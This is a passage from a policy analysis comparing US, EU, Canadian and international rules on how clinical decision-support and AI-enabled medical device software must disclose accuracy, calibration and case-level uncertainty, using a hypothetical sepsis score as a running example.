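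The exemption gives makers a reason to disclose, since disclosure can spare them device regulation. But this incentive is missing for urgent software, where the FDA thinks overreliance is most likely. A sepsis alarm, for example, is regulated as a device however much its maker discloses, so any duty to reveal its uncertainty has to come from the rules for devices.

### What the FDA asks about regulated devices

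The FDA's most detailed proposals for regulated software are in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. Makers generally need the agency's permission to sell such software, and the draft describes what they should submit and what the labelling should include. It states that "All performance estimates should be provided with confidence intervals." The labelling should also explain what the output means, how performance differs between important groups of patients, and any limitations the maker knows of. For instance, when the software suggests a rare form of a disease, users may need to know that the training data included only a few patients with it.

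The FDA illustrates this with a fictional product that screens for "Disease X" by analysing electrocardiograms. In a test on 25,000 patients, its sensitivity was 84%, with a 95% confidence interval of 82.9% to 85%. Of the patients with a positive result, 55.3% had the disease (54.1% to 56.4%). The agency suggests putting such figures in plain language, for example by explaining that among 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease, the software correctly identifies 168 and wrongly flags another 136.

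The clinician sees much less information on the screen, which shows one of three messages: disease present, disease not likely, or an error because the recording failed the quality checks. Every patient with a positive result gets the same message, whether the model's score was very high or only just over the threshold. The interval around 55.3% is about two percentage points wide because the study was large, but any one patient with a positive result has only a slightly better than even chance of having the disease. A maker could follow this example, publish very precise figures and still disclose no uncertainty about individual cases apart from rejecting bad recordings.

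The draft says that CDS which predicts outcomes may need a calibration analysis in its submission to the FDA, and it lists calibration plots among the ways to evaluate a continuous risk score. Makers should also explain to the agency any calibration of the model's output. But the performance measures that the draft suggests for the labelling, such as sensitivity, predictive values and the area under the curve, do not include calibration. The FDA might therefore see evidence on whether about 30% of patients given a 30% risk have the predicted outcome, while clinicians do not.

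The draft also calls information about output uncertainty important "because it helps reviewers understand how to interpret device outputs", and the reviewers are FDA staff. It suggests that makers quantify this uncertainty with repeatability studies, which measure the same patient several times with the same operator and device, and reproducibility studies, which change the operator or device. The results include the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

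Suppose a skin-lesion app scores five photographs of the same mole at 28, 30, 31, 29 and 32. The mean is 30, the standard deviation is about 1.6 and the coefficient of variation is about 5%. This suggests that small changes in angle and lighting have little effect on the score, but it does not show that the score is right. The FDA notes that a precision study does not measure the clinical reference standard, meaning the best available test for the disease. An app that gave every melanoma a steady score of 30 would therefore do very well in such a study.

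Repeatability would also reveal little about many risk scores. A conventional sepsis model normally gives the same score each time it processes the same record, so its standard deviation would be zero even if a model trained on different people would have given that patient a very different risk. Repeatability studies suit devices that take measurements and language models whose answers change from one run to the next, but they are a poor substitute for calibration or instability analysis in a risk calculator.

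The draft is more helpful on whether information changes decisions. When a clinician interprets the output, the FDA wants makers to consider the performance of the "human-device team" and not only the model. For software that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence usually comes from a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the software. If the product includes a confidence display, the study tests the display and the rest of the software together. Finding out whether the display itself helps would also require comparing the product with and without it.

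The agency warns that explanations and visualisations could "significantly mislead users" if makers have not designed and tested them well for those users. It mentions evidence that appropriate transparency information can more than double willingness to use a device. Greater willingness does not mean appropriate reliance, because a clinician who likes a product more may also follow it more often when it is wrong. Disclosure may also be an inadequate safeguard if a device carries a significant clinical risk, such as poor performance in some group of patients.

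The guidance FDA issued in January 2025 was a draft, marked "Not for Implementation". *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, a work plan from the agency's device centre, puts the final version on its B-list, the lower-priority of two publication lists. That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026. The final guidance would state the agency's settled view, but it would still consist of recommendations.

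### Binding conditions for particular types of device

The FDA can issue regulations that set binding conditions for particular types of device. When it authorises a novel product of low or moderate risk, it usually creates a new device type and sets "special controls", which later products of that type must also meet. These controls can include accuracy thresholds and labelling requirements.

21 CFR 862.1355 sets accuracy requirements for integrated continuous glucose monitors, which can send their readings to other devices, such as insulin pumps. For readings from 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre, the maker must show that more than 70% fall within 15% of a laboratory measurement in adults. This threshold applies to the lower one-sided 95% confidence bound, so the observed share must exceed 70% by enough to allow for chance. If 72 of 100 independent readings were close enough, the lower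 bound would be about 65% and the monitor would fail. To limit dangerous errors, the rule also requires that no matching laboratory value be above 180 when the monitor reads below 70.

Manufacturers must tell users how accurate a glucose monitor is in each of several glucose ranges, how often it gives false alerts or misses real events, and how often and for how long data go missing. These figures don't give a margin of error for each reading, but someone with a reading of 60 can look up how the monitor performed at low glucose levels, which is more relevant than its average performance.

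A regulator could ask for the same from a risk score. The labelling for a sepsis alarm might state the proportion of patients in each score band who had sepsis, with a confidence interval. The validation study of the Sepsis ImmunoScore already reports likelihood ratios for four risk categories. Band-level figures would not give the uncertainty for an individual case, since patients in the same band can differ, but makers could calculate them from their ordinary validation data.

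The regulation for adjunctive predictive cardiovascular indicators, 21 CFR 870.2210, covers software that is closer to CDS. This software analyses cardiovascular vital signs to predict a future event, such as a drop in blood pressure. The labelling must explain how to interpret the output and state that clinicians should use it alongside other vital signs and patient information. It must also give the time before the predicted event, the key assumptions behind the calculation, factors in the sensor data that may affect the result, the expected performance for the intended patients, and a summary of the validation results. Before the device goes on sale, the maker must assess the risk that users will misinterpret its output.

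Here too, the law does not require an interval or a confidence rating for each patient. It does show that the FDA can tailor disclosure duties to the product, down to the time horizon of a prediction. The drawback is that the FDA does this one device type at a time and cannot regulate software outside device law.

### Calibration as a test for generative AI

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026, covers language models and other AI systems that produce new content. It is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency states that the paper proposes no policy changes and does not address whether the approaches it discusses would need new legal powers. Comments closed on 19 October.

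Formal policy could be months or years away, according to the law firm Covington's client alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The alert cites as precedent the FDA's earlier work on AI devices, which produced a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the key guidance some years later.

The paper's central idea is to assess a generative AI device somewhat as doctors are assessed, with standardised tests of competence followed by checks in realistic clinical settings. The tests would cover up to ten elements, depending on the product's use and risk. Element S.3, in the safety group, is "Calibration, uncertainty, clinical deferral". Under this element, the agency would count false confidence on contested or outdated information as a safety failure, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion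 Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps makers through FDA review.

S.3 differs from a duty to disclose because it would test how the product behaves, whereas a labelling rule requires the maker to publish a figure. Disclosure and behaviour are closely connected in a language model, because it can express its confidence in the answer itself. If an assistant writes that a patient "almost certainly" has pneumonia, the clinician has already received a statement of uncertainty about that case, which may or may not be accurate. A calibration test could therefore improve what clinicians see without prescribing a number or a colour for the screen.

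Much would depend on the test questions. GPT-5, for example, was well calibrated on ordinary exam questions but seldom chose "insufficient information" when Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the right answer. A benchmark with only answerable questions would miss this weakness. The FDA envisages testing the final product as the maker configures it for use, not just the underlying model. This matters because the maker's instructions and safeguards could change how confident the answers sound.

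A product could easily pass a test that rewarded only caution by refusing to answer. The paper guards against this by also counting excessive refusal as a failure under S.2, which concerns staying within the product's intended scope, and unnecessary escalation as a failure under S.1. Scoring refusals as well as errors would also reduce the incentive to filter out hard cases, as in the FDA's example of devices A and B.

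Boilerplate warnings also carry little weight under the paper's risk framework, which is concerned with how strongly an output directs someone to act and how serious the consequences of an error would be. Innolitics reports that adding "talk to your doctor" to a directive answer does not make it less directive. The same reasoning should apply to a standard warning that "AI can make mistakes", which would appear under both good and bad answers and give the clinician no information about the case.

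An FDA advisory committee has recommended that makers of generative AI devices provide a broader set of evidence before sale, including uncertainty estimates, error rates and the rate of "hallucinations", or fabricated statements. The committee recognised that makers may struggle to do this when their product uses another company's model, for example because they can't access its internal probabilities or don't know what data it was trained on. The discussion paper suggests that model developers could voluntarily file such information with the FDA in confidence, and device makers could refer to it with permission. That would help the agency's reviewers, but clinicians would not see the information.

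The FDA is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it closely after sale. Innolitics favours this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of the model and that monitoring catches failures such studies cannot predict. It has a commercial interest in the proposal, since it sells services to the makers who would save money. If the FDA did accept weaker evidence at launch, the first hospitals to use a product would need to know that its performance figures were less reliable.

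Few products would face these tests now. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared one narrow language-model function, from the company UpDoc, for use under a clinician's supervision. A spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that the paper is meant to inform future guidance. That guidance would still not affect assistants that only list possible diagnoses for a clinician to review.

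### Model information in electronic health records

Federal certification rules for health record software cover some of the tools that device law does not. The Department of Health and Human Services certifies this software, and hospitals and many clinicians must use certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. In January 2024 the department published a rule, HTI-1, that added a certification criterion for decision support at 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11). The criterion applies to predictive tools that a certified developer supplies with its record system, whether or not the FDA regards them as devices. A typical example is a sepsis score built into a hospital's record system.

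The developer must give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool. These describe the tool's output, whom it is for, which uses to avoid, what data went into it, how the developer tested it and how often it will be updated. They include measures of validity and fairness, both on data from the same source as the training data and, where available, on data from elsewhere. If nobody has validated the tool on outside data, users must be able to see that this information is missing.

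That last requirement may be the most valuable one for a hospital. Calibration often fails when a model moves to a new site, so "no external validation" is a clear reason to test the model locally before relying on its score. But the source attributes describe the product and do not change from one patient to the next, and the rule sets no minimum for accuracy or calibration. A nurse looking at a 30% risk would have to leave the patient's chart and open a separate description to read the attributes.

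In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements, which it called AI "model cards", in a rule known as HTI-5. The proposal was part of a deregulatory package that would delete or revise more than half of the certification criteria. The department said it aimed to reduce the burden on developers and leave more room for innovation. The source attributes remain a condition of certification unless a final rule removes them.

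The burden argument has some force if clinicians rarely open the descriptions, since developers then compile and update them for little benefit at the bedside. But a hospital's informatics team can also use the information to decide whether to turn a tool on and where to set its threshold, and it needs to do this only once for each version. If the requirement were removed, that team would depend on what developers volunteer or what the hospital can negotiate in its contract. Without it, the main federal encouragement to publish validation results for predictive tools that also fall outside device law would be the FDA's nonbinding advice on how to stay exempt.

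## European Union rules

European device law covers more CDS than American law because it lacks the American exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can check. Its rules on written information are also binding, whereas much of the FDA's advice is not. Yet neither the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) nor the AI Act expressly requires software to show on screen how uncertain an output is for an individual patient. The MDR's duty to indicate a device's "limits of accuracy" and the AI Act's duty to enable human oversight come close. The oversight duty does not apply to devices until August 2028, and EU legislators are still debating whether it should apply to them directly.

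### Which software is a device, and in which class

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), adopted in 2017, treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction, prognosis or treatment. It does not cover software that only stores or transmits records. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the law that preceded the MDR, that a program checking a patient's prescriptions for interactions and excessive doses was a device, even though it never acts on the patient's body.

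In the European Union, whether software counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. A language-model assistant sold to suggest diagnoses for individual patients is therefore a device, even where the FDA would choose not to enforce its own rules. A general-purpose chatbot that a doctor uses for the same task is not a device unless its maker promotes it for medical use.

Rule 11 of the MDR assigns the software to a risk class. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors vital signs is in class IIb if a change in them could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

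Sepsis can kill within days, so a literal reading of the rule puts a sepsis score in class III. A maker might argue for class IIb because staff also examine the patient. However, official guidance, MDCG 2019-11, places software that reads scans to guide treatment for acute stroke in class III, even though a doctor is involved there too. For devices in class IIa or higher, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state) must assess the maker's work. Makers of class III devices must also publish a summary of safety and clinical performance.

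### What the maker has to write down

The MDR's most important requirements for disclosure are in Annex I. Section 23.4 requires the instructions for use to cover the device's performance characteristics, the intended patients and users, the remaining risks, the limitations of use, and any specifications the user needs to operate the device appropriately.

This amounts to a loosely defined performance statement. The annex does not name a measure for software or require a confidence interval. A maker could report a sensitivity of 80% after detecting 40 of 50 sepsis cases or 4,000 of 5,000. The 95% interval is about 67% to 89% for the smaller sample and about 79% to 81% for the larger one, but the sentence in the instructions could be the same. A notified body may well ask to see the interval, but the wording of section 23.4 does not oblige the maker to give it to clinicians.

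The safety and performance information is the same for every patient, and the maker also has a choice about where to put it. Section 23.1 allows it on the device, on its packaging or in the instructions, and requires it on the maker's website if there is one. Warnings that need the user's immediate attention belong on the label, but the maker can keep them short and put the detail in the instructions.

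Some requirements affect what the software shows. Section 14.6 requires the design of a display scale to suit its users and their surroundings. Section 18.4 requires devices that monitor a patient's clinical parameters to have alarms for situations that could lead to death or severe deterioration. It does not require an alarm to indicate how likely it is to be false.

Section 22.3 goes further for devices meant for lay people, which must, where appropriate, warn the user if they have failed to produce a valid result. This rule would help someone photographing a mole at home, but not a dermatologist using a professional version of the same software. The drafters may have expected professionals to recognise a failed test. It is reasonable to expect them to notice a blurred photograph, but a sepsis score calculated without a lactate result can look exactly like any other score.

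The MDR's general rules on risk management are another possible basis for requiring a confidence display. Makers must reduce risks first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings and other information. Suppose a maker's usability study found that nurses were reassured by scores that were low only because a lactate result was missing. If a flag beside the score prevented this mistake, the maker would find it hard to defend relying on a paragraph in the manual. A notified body could press for the flag under existing law, but it would need evidence that the flag works, and its decision would apply only to that product. Other hospitals and makers might never hear of the decision because the technical documentation is not public.

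### Do "limits of accuracy" apply to a risk score?

Section 15.1 of Annex I requires diagnostic devices and devices with a measuring function to be accurate, precise and stable enough for their purpose. The section continues, "The limits of accuracy shall be indicated by the manufacturer."

If a thermometer is accurate to within 0.1 °C, a reading of 38.4 °C means a temperature between 38.3 °C and 38.5 °C. The maker states the limits once, in the instructions, and the nurse can apply them to every reading. If a sepsis score had limits that could be applied to each patient's score in the same way, the MDR would already require makers to disclose case-level uncertainty.

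A sepsis score probably does not have a "measuring function". Commission guidance from 1998 (MEDDEV 2.1/5), written for the earlier directives, applies the term mainly to devices that measure a physiological or anatomical quantity and either give the result in legal units or compare it with a reference point in those units. A probability of sepsis does not fit that description.

The other category, diagnostic devices, is more promising and plainly fits the mammogram reader. But the MDR's definition of a medical device lists prediction separately from diagnosis, so the maker of a score that forecasts sepsis over the next 24 hours could argue that the score is not a diagnostic device. A regulator might reply that hospitals use it to find patients who have sepsis now. Much would depend on the maker's own statement of intended purpose.

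Even if the section applies, it is unclear what the limits would describe. A laboratory can check a thermometer against a more accurate one, but nobody can observe a patient's true risk to check the software's estimate. The maker would have to use results for groups of patients instead, such as sensitivity and specificity, or a calibration curve with its confidence interval. The closest equivalent to the thermometer's tolerance might be a statement for each band of scores, for example that among test patients given a risk of 25% to 35%, 28% had sepsis (95% interval 22% to 35%).

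Other parts of the MDR suggest that the drafters had measuring instruments in mind. Section 23.4 gives "the degree of accuracy claimed" as an example of information that users need, but only for devices with a measuring function. Annex II, on technical documentation, requires a description of how the maker ensured the stated accuracy, again only for measuring devices. However, section 15.1 names diagnostic devices separately, which would be pointless if the section covered only measuring instruments.

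MDCG 2019-11 covers which software is a device and what class it belongs in, so it does not settle whether makers must disclose uncertainty. The most defensible reading of the EU rules is that a maker of diagnostic software must state how accurate the software is across groups of patients, and may do so in the instructions. Requiring the software to print a range beside each patient's risk would be a very strained reading, and a maker could argue strongly that the law gave no warning of such a duty.

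### Software that works from laboratory results

A sepsis score often combines vital signs with blood results, and the blood results can bring it under the in vitro diagnostic regulation (IVDR) instead of the MDR. The IVDR, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), covers tests on samples taken from the body, including software that interprets them. Under MDCG 2019-11, the choice between the two laws depends on whether data from such tests substantially drive the software's intended purpose. A score built on a panel of blood markers would probably come under the IVDR, and one that relies mostly on pulse, breathing and blood pressure under the MDR.

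The IVDR is more specific about performance. Section 9.1 of its *Annex I General Safety and Performance Requirements* divides it into analytical performance, which includes precision and accuracy, and clinical performance, which includes sensitivity, specificity, positive and negative predictive values, likelihood ratios, and expected values in healthy and affected populations. The instructions for use must report both.

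All the measures on the list describe groups of patients. Likelihood ratios are a useful addition because a hospital can apply them to its own rate of sepsis. The list doesn't mention calibration, although the words "such as" allow for it.

Section 9.2 requires the device to maintain its performance throughout the lifetime its maker indicates. For risk scores, this could matter more than the figures in the first manual, because calibration can drift after the sale. The section gives a regulator grounds to ask how the maker would notice such drift.

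### Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems. CDS is high-risk if it uses AI, is a device or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. According to *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), by the consultancy OpenRegulatory, this covers most AI devices that need such an assessment and leaves their MDR class unchanged. A simple calculator that adds up points by fixed rules may not count as AI, in which case only device law applies.

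Article 13 of the AI Act covers the instructions that makers give to deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a system, such as hospitals. The instructions must include the expected level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe performance for particular groups of people and specify the input data. A maker that knows its sepsis score is less accurate without a lactate result must therefore say so in the instructions.

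This duty calls for a fuller performance statement than the MDR requires. The instructions must also describe any technical ability the software has to explain its output, but the maker does not have to build one. Someone arguing for case-level disclosure could rely on the article's opening requirement that the system be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A maker would answer that clear instructions meet that requirement.

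Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the maker must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. This declaration is also a performance statement. The article sets no minimum and does not require a confidence interval or a particular metric. A maker could report only the area under the curve, which would not reveal that a score overestimates risk.

The same article requires high-risk systems to handle errors and inconsistencies as well as possible. Software can do this by filling in a missing lactate result with an estimate. It can then continue to produce a score, but unless the screen shows that a value was estimated, the clinician has less reason to suspect a problem than if the software had stopped.

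Article 14, on human oversight, provides the strongest argument for disclosing case-level uncertainty. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and decide in a given situation to disregard it.

Two patients may each have a displayed risk of 30%, even though one has a complete set of recent results and the other has no lactate result and a white cell count from the previous day. A nurse who sees only "30%" for both has little basis for trusting one score more than the other. If oversight means being able to override the software in the right cases, the maker arguably has to disclose this difference in the data.

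Article 14 requires only what is appropriate and proportionate, and it lets makers either build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. Training, a chapter on limitations and a general warning about automation bias might be enough. The text does not mention confidence displays or require makers to prove that clinicians rely on the software less when it is wrong. Taken literally, it requires neither a performance statement nor disclosure of uncertainty for each case. Regulators could still read it as requiring case-by-case disclosure for products where clinicians would otherwise have no way of spotting an unreliable output.

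Staff training has also become a weaker safeguard. The AI Act originally required makers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Under a 2026 amendment, they need only take measures to support AI literacy and do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

### How the two laws fit together, and when the duties start

The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) is the main official explanation of how the laws interact. It is a set of questions and answers adopted jointly by the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national device authorities, and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board. According to a summary by the certification company NSF, also titled *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), high-risk device software has to comply with both laws, and the AI Act adds requirements for transparency and human oversight. Makers can use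 one quality system and one set of technical documents for both, so long as these fully cover each law. For example, a single section of the manual could give the MDR's performance characteristics and the AI Act's accuracy metrics.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act.

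Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so a sepsis score that ranks people in an emergency department might belong on both lists. Under the omnibus, such a product follows the device assessment procedure. It is debatable whether the earlier date would apply.

A maker that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the duties begin can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. A sepsis score launched in June 2028 could remain on sale for years without the disclosures in Articles 13 and 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may include software sold to some public hospitals.

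The exemption could discourage improvements. A maker that redesigns an ageing model to restore its calibration, or adds a way to abstain, risks triggering the full set of duties, which it could avoid by leaving the old model alone. Small updates should not trigger those duties, but the word "significant" is vague enough that cautious lawyers could advise against useful changes.

The omnibus may also narrow the duties before they start. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt rules on where makers can disregard parts of the AI Act, including Articles 13 to 15, because product law already gives equal or better protection. These rules must not reduce overall protection. The Commission could plausibly find that the IVDR's list of performance measures overlaps with Article 15. An equivalent of Article 14 would be harder to find in device law, since the MDR's annex does not mention automation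 bias. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on applying the laws together.

### The proposed revision of device law

A more drastic change is possible. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the MDR and IVDR. According to its full title, as given by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the proposal would also amend the list in Annex I of the AI Act. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under the laws in Section A of that list, which currently include the MDR and IVDR. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products under the laws in Section B, and Articles 13 to 15 are not among them.

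*Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that the proposal would make device rules the primary framework for this software. Parliament had already tried something similar through the omnibus. The amendments it adopted on 26 March 2026 would have moved the laws in Section A to Section B (IPN, *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, 2026), but the final text did this only for machinery.

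Industry sees an advantage in one set of rules. MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* describes Parliament's approach as a single, streamlined path to compliance. Opponents doubt that the protections would survive the move. *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), by the campaign group Health Action International, opposes the omnibus amendments, arguing that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose meaningful high-risk obligations. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned in September of a "sector exit" for devices. TÜV-Verband represents German testing companies, some of which are paid to assess devices.

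The effect on uncertainty disclosure depends on what device law would say in place of the AI Act. When legislators moved machinery to Section B, they required the Commission to add equivalent requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. If they did the same for devices and kept the substance of Articles 13 to 15, clinicians would lose little. Without equivalent requirements, makers would be bound only by the MDR's brief reference to "performance characteristics" and its general rules on risk, and the best legal argument for case-level disclosure would disappear.

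If a change to Rule 11 moved some software down to class I, that software would no longer need review by a notified body, and so would no longer be high-risk under the AI Act's test for products.

None of this can become law until Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on one text. Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. In November 2026, Redacción Médica reported in *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* that the full Parliament would vote in December. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 8 December, according to *Medizinprodukte*, a TÜV-Verband statement that warns of weaker safety requirements for AI.

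### No standard for reporting uncertainty yet

EU laws often state a goal and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A maker that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. A standard could therefore define "appropriate accuracy" quite precisely without any change to the AI Act.

The harmonised standard for managing device risks, EN ISO 14971, covers how to identify and control hazards but does not prescribe a way to report the uncertainty of a prediction. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting AI Act standards on topics including accuracy, transparency and human oversight. The omnibus cites the late arrival of standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties, and it requires the Commission to request new ones that would help makers comply with the AI Act and product law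 together.

No finished harmonised standard appears to specify how CDS should report case-level uncertainty. Its drafters would have to settle questions the legislation leaves open, such as which sources of uncertainty an interval must cover. A standard could do more good at first by requiring the instructions to include calibration results, confidence intervals and abstention rates, which makers already know how to calculate.

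### What the maker of a sepsis score must disclose

The table shows how these rules apply to the hypothetical sepsis score from the first section if the score uses AI, comes under the MDR and needs a notified body. The AI Act column describes the duties that are due to apply from August 2028.

| Information | MDR | AI Act | Must it appear beside the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity or another measure of overall performance | Yes, in the instructions | Yes, with the metric named | No |
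| Confidence interval around that measure | Not expressly | Not expressly | No |
| Performance in groups such as older patients | Only if needed for appropriate use or as a limitation | Yes, when appropriate | No |
| Conditions that reduce accuracy, such as a missing lactate result | Yes, as a limitation or remaining risk | Yes, if known or foreseeable | Not expressly, but risk management or Article 14 may justify a flag |
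| Calibration of the stated risks | Not expressly | Not expressly | No |
| Range around this patient's risk | No | No | No |
| Notice that this patient is unlike the training data | Not expressly | Not expressly | Not expressly, though Article 14 may support it |

The maker could thus display only "30%" for the 67-year-old man's risk. Its manual would have to report how the score performed in testing and explain that missing results make it less reliable. The nurse would have to remember that explanation and notice that this patient has no lactate result. Adding a flag for missing results would take little work, because the software already detects which inputs are missing.

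The maker may face more legal risk from the percentage itself than from the missing range. Article 7 of the MDR prohibits text and signs that could mislead users about a device's properties or performance. If the maker knew that only 15 of every 100 patients given a 30% risk developed sepsis, a regulator could argue that the bare figure was misleading. The maker could respond by recalibrating the score. It could also relabel the score as "30 points" or "medium risk", which would avoid a false probability but give the clinician less information.

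## Rules in other countries, and how the regimes compare

Canada, the United Kingdom and the main international forum of device regulators have published advice on machine-learning devices that mentions uncertainty. None of it requires software to show a clinician how reliable an individual patient's result is. Canada's regulator has proposed that manufacturers estimate the uncertainty of a device's outputs and justify their method, but they would submit the estimate to the regulator.

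### Canada: an estimate for the regulator

Health Canada's draft *Pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023) is for makers seeking a licence for a device in Class II, III or IV, the three higher risk classes. It lists an "estimate of the uncertainty of the outputs", with supporting evidence and a justification of the method, among the test results to consider including in an application. This wording is broad enough to cover uncertainty about individual patients, so the maker of a sepsis score could submit instability intervals, for example.

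The justification may be more useful than the estimate, because without it a maker can choose a method that makes the product look better. Barreñada and colleagues' ovarian tumour models showed how much a range narrows when it leaves out the developers' choices. A maker who submitted the narrow range to Health Canada would have to explain why it left out those choices. The FDA's draft guidance instead suggests repeatability studies, which reveal little about many risk scores.

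Clinicians would learn less than the regulator. Health Canada suggests that the labelling explain "any information provided to help users interpret each output", such as confidence scores. This applies only to scores the maker has chosen to display, so adding one creates extra work. The draft is more demanding about group-level figures, suggesting that labelling include detailed test results, results for subgroups, and confidence intervals.

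It also suggests that labelling tell users how to perform "calibrations, local validation and ongoing performance monitoring". Here, "calibrations" could just mean adjusting the software to a site. The draft includes no specific request for makers to compare stated risks with observed outcomes.

Health Canada's draft points out that the reference standard used to judge the software can itself be wrong, a source of doubt that confidence intervals miss. Sepsis, for example, has no single definitive test, so experts who review the same records may disagree about who had it. If they mislabel 5 of 100 patients, even perfect software will appear wrong about those five. The draft therefore suggests that makers describe the uncertainty in the reference standard in their applications.

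All of this is advice, and a maker who lacks an item on the list should give a reason or offer alternative information. The final version appeared in February 2025 as Health Canada's *Pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025), though the regulator's index, *Guidance documents on medical devices*, now dates it 1 April 2026. The law firm BLG summarised the 2025 version in *Health Canada's evolving regulatory framework for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025). According to the summary, the risks that makers should analyse now include confabulated and misleading generated text, which the 2023 draft did not mention. The summary does not mention an uncertainty estimate, so the 2023 wording, which was a proposal, may not match Health Canada's current position.

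Canada can bind individual makers through device licences. NSF's *New Health Canada Guidance Documents for Medical Devices Published (March/April 2026)* (2026) explains that guidance lacks the force of law, but the terms and conditions on a licence are enforceable. Since 1 January 2026, the health minister has been able to impose or change these terms at any point in a device's life. The terms can require a maker to run tests and submit the results. The minister could plausibly require the maker of a sepsis score to check its calibration in Canadian hospitals every year. That would be stronger than anything in the guidance, but it would apply to only one product, and the results would again go to the regulator.

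### The joint transparency principles

The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) came closer to recommending a confidence display in principles they issued jointly. The MHRA published the text in Britain in June 2024 as *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, and Health Canada published it under the same title. The regulators consider it good practice to communicate a device's clinically relevant limitations, which can include "confidence intervals associated with the provided outputs".

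That phrase could mean two things. A device's output is normally what it produces for a patient, which suggests a range around the individual result, such as "30% (18% to 45%)". But the other items on the list, such as known biases and gaps in the data, are facts about the product that stay the same from one patient to the next, so the phrase could instead mean the interval around a performance figure, such as "80% sensitivity (76% to 84%)". A maker who preferred the second reading could put the interval in the manual. Advice to use the "user interface" would not rule this out, because the regulators define that term to include training, packaging and labelling as well as the screen.

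The advice on timing is clearer. The three regulators suggest that on-screen instructions or warnings may be appropriate "when certain input or output features are present". A flag for a missing lactate result would fit this description, as would a notice that a score is right at the alert threshold. The regulators also suggest telling users about known circumstances in which a device's input will not match the data behind it. If nobody had tested the software on pregnant women, its maker could follow both suggestions by stating this in the manual and showing an on-screen warning whenever the patient was pregnant.

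Regulators favor transparency partly because they expect it to foster trust in the technology and encourage people to adopt it, but a confidence display should make clinicians trust some results less. Makers who treat transparency mainly as a way to win trust may prefer to disclose reassuring information.

The regulators describe the principles as "considerations", and a maker who ignores them breaks no rule.

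### What the international forum has agreed

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) includes the regulators discussed so far and others, such as those of Australia, China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. In January 2025 it adopted the ten principles in its *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). They are nearly identical to those the American, British and Canadian regulators issued in 2021, as Al-Faruque and Mezher reported in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (2025).

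Under the sixth principle, which concerns the choice and design of the model, makers should consider "uncertainty and variability in the device inputs, outputs, and clinical use conditions", a phrase that closely follows the 2021 text from the FDA and its partners. A maker could follow this principle by choosing a more stable model, without ever mentioning uncertainty to clinicians. The ninth principle lists what users should receive, including performance in subgroups, acceptable inputs and known limitations, but not confidence in individual outputs. The IMDRF describes the principles as a "call to action" to standards bodies and regulators, so they place no duty on makers.

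A later IMDRF draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), addresses the problem much more directly. Its list of risks includes "lack of explanation on probability of error", inputs unlike the training data, and poor calibration when a device is used in conditions different from those in which it was validated. However, its proposed labelling omits the probability of error, though it includes measured performance, subgroup performance and an explanation of how to interpret the output.

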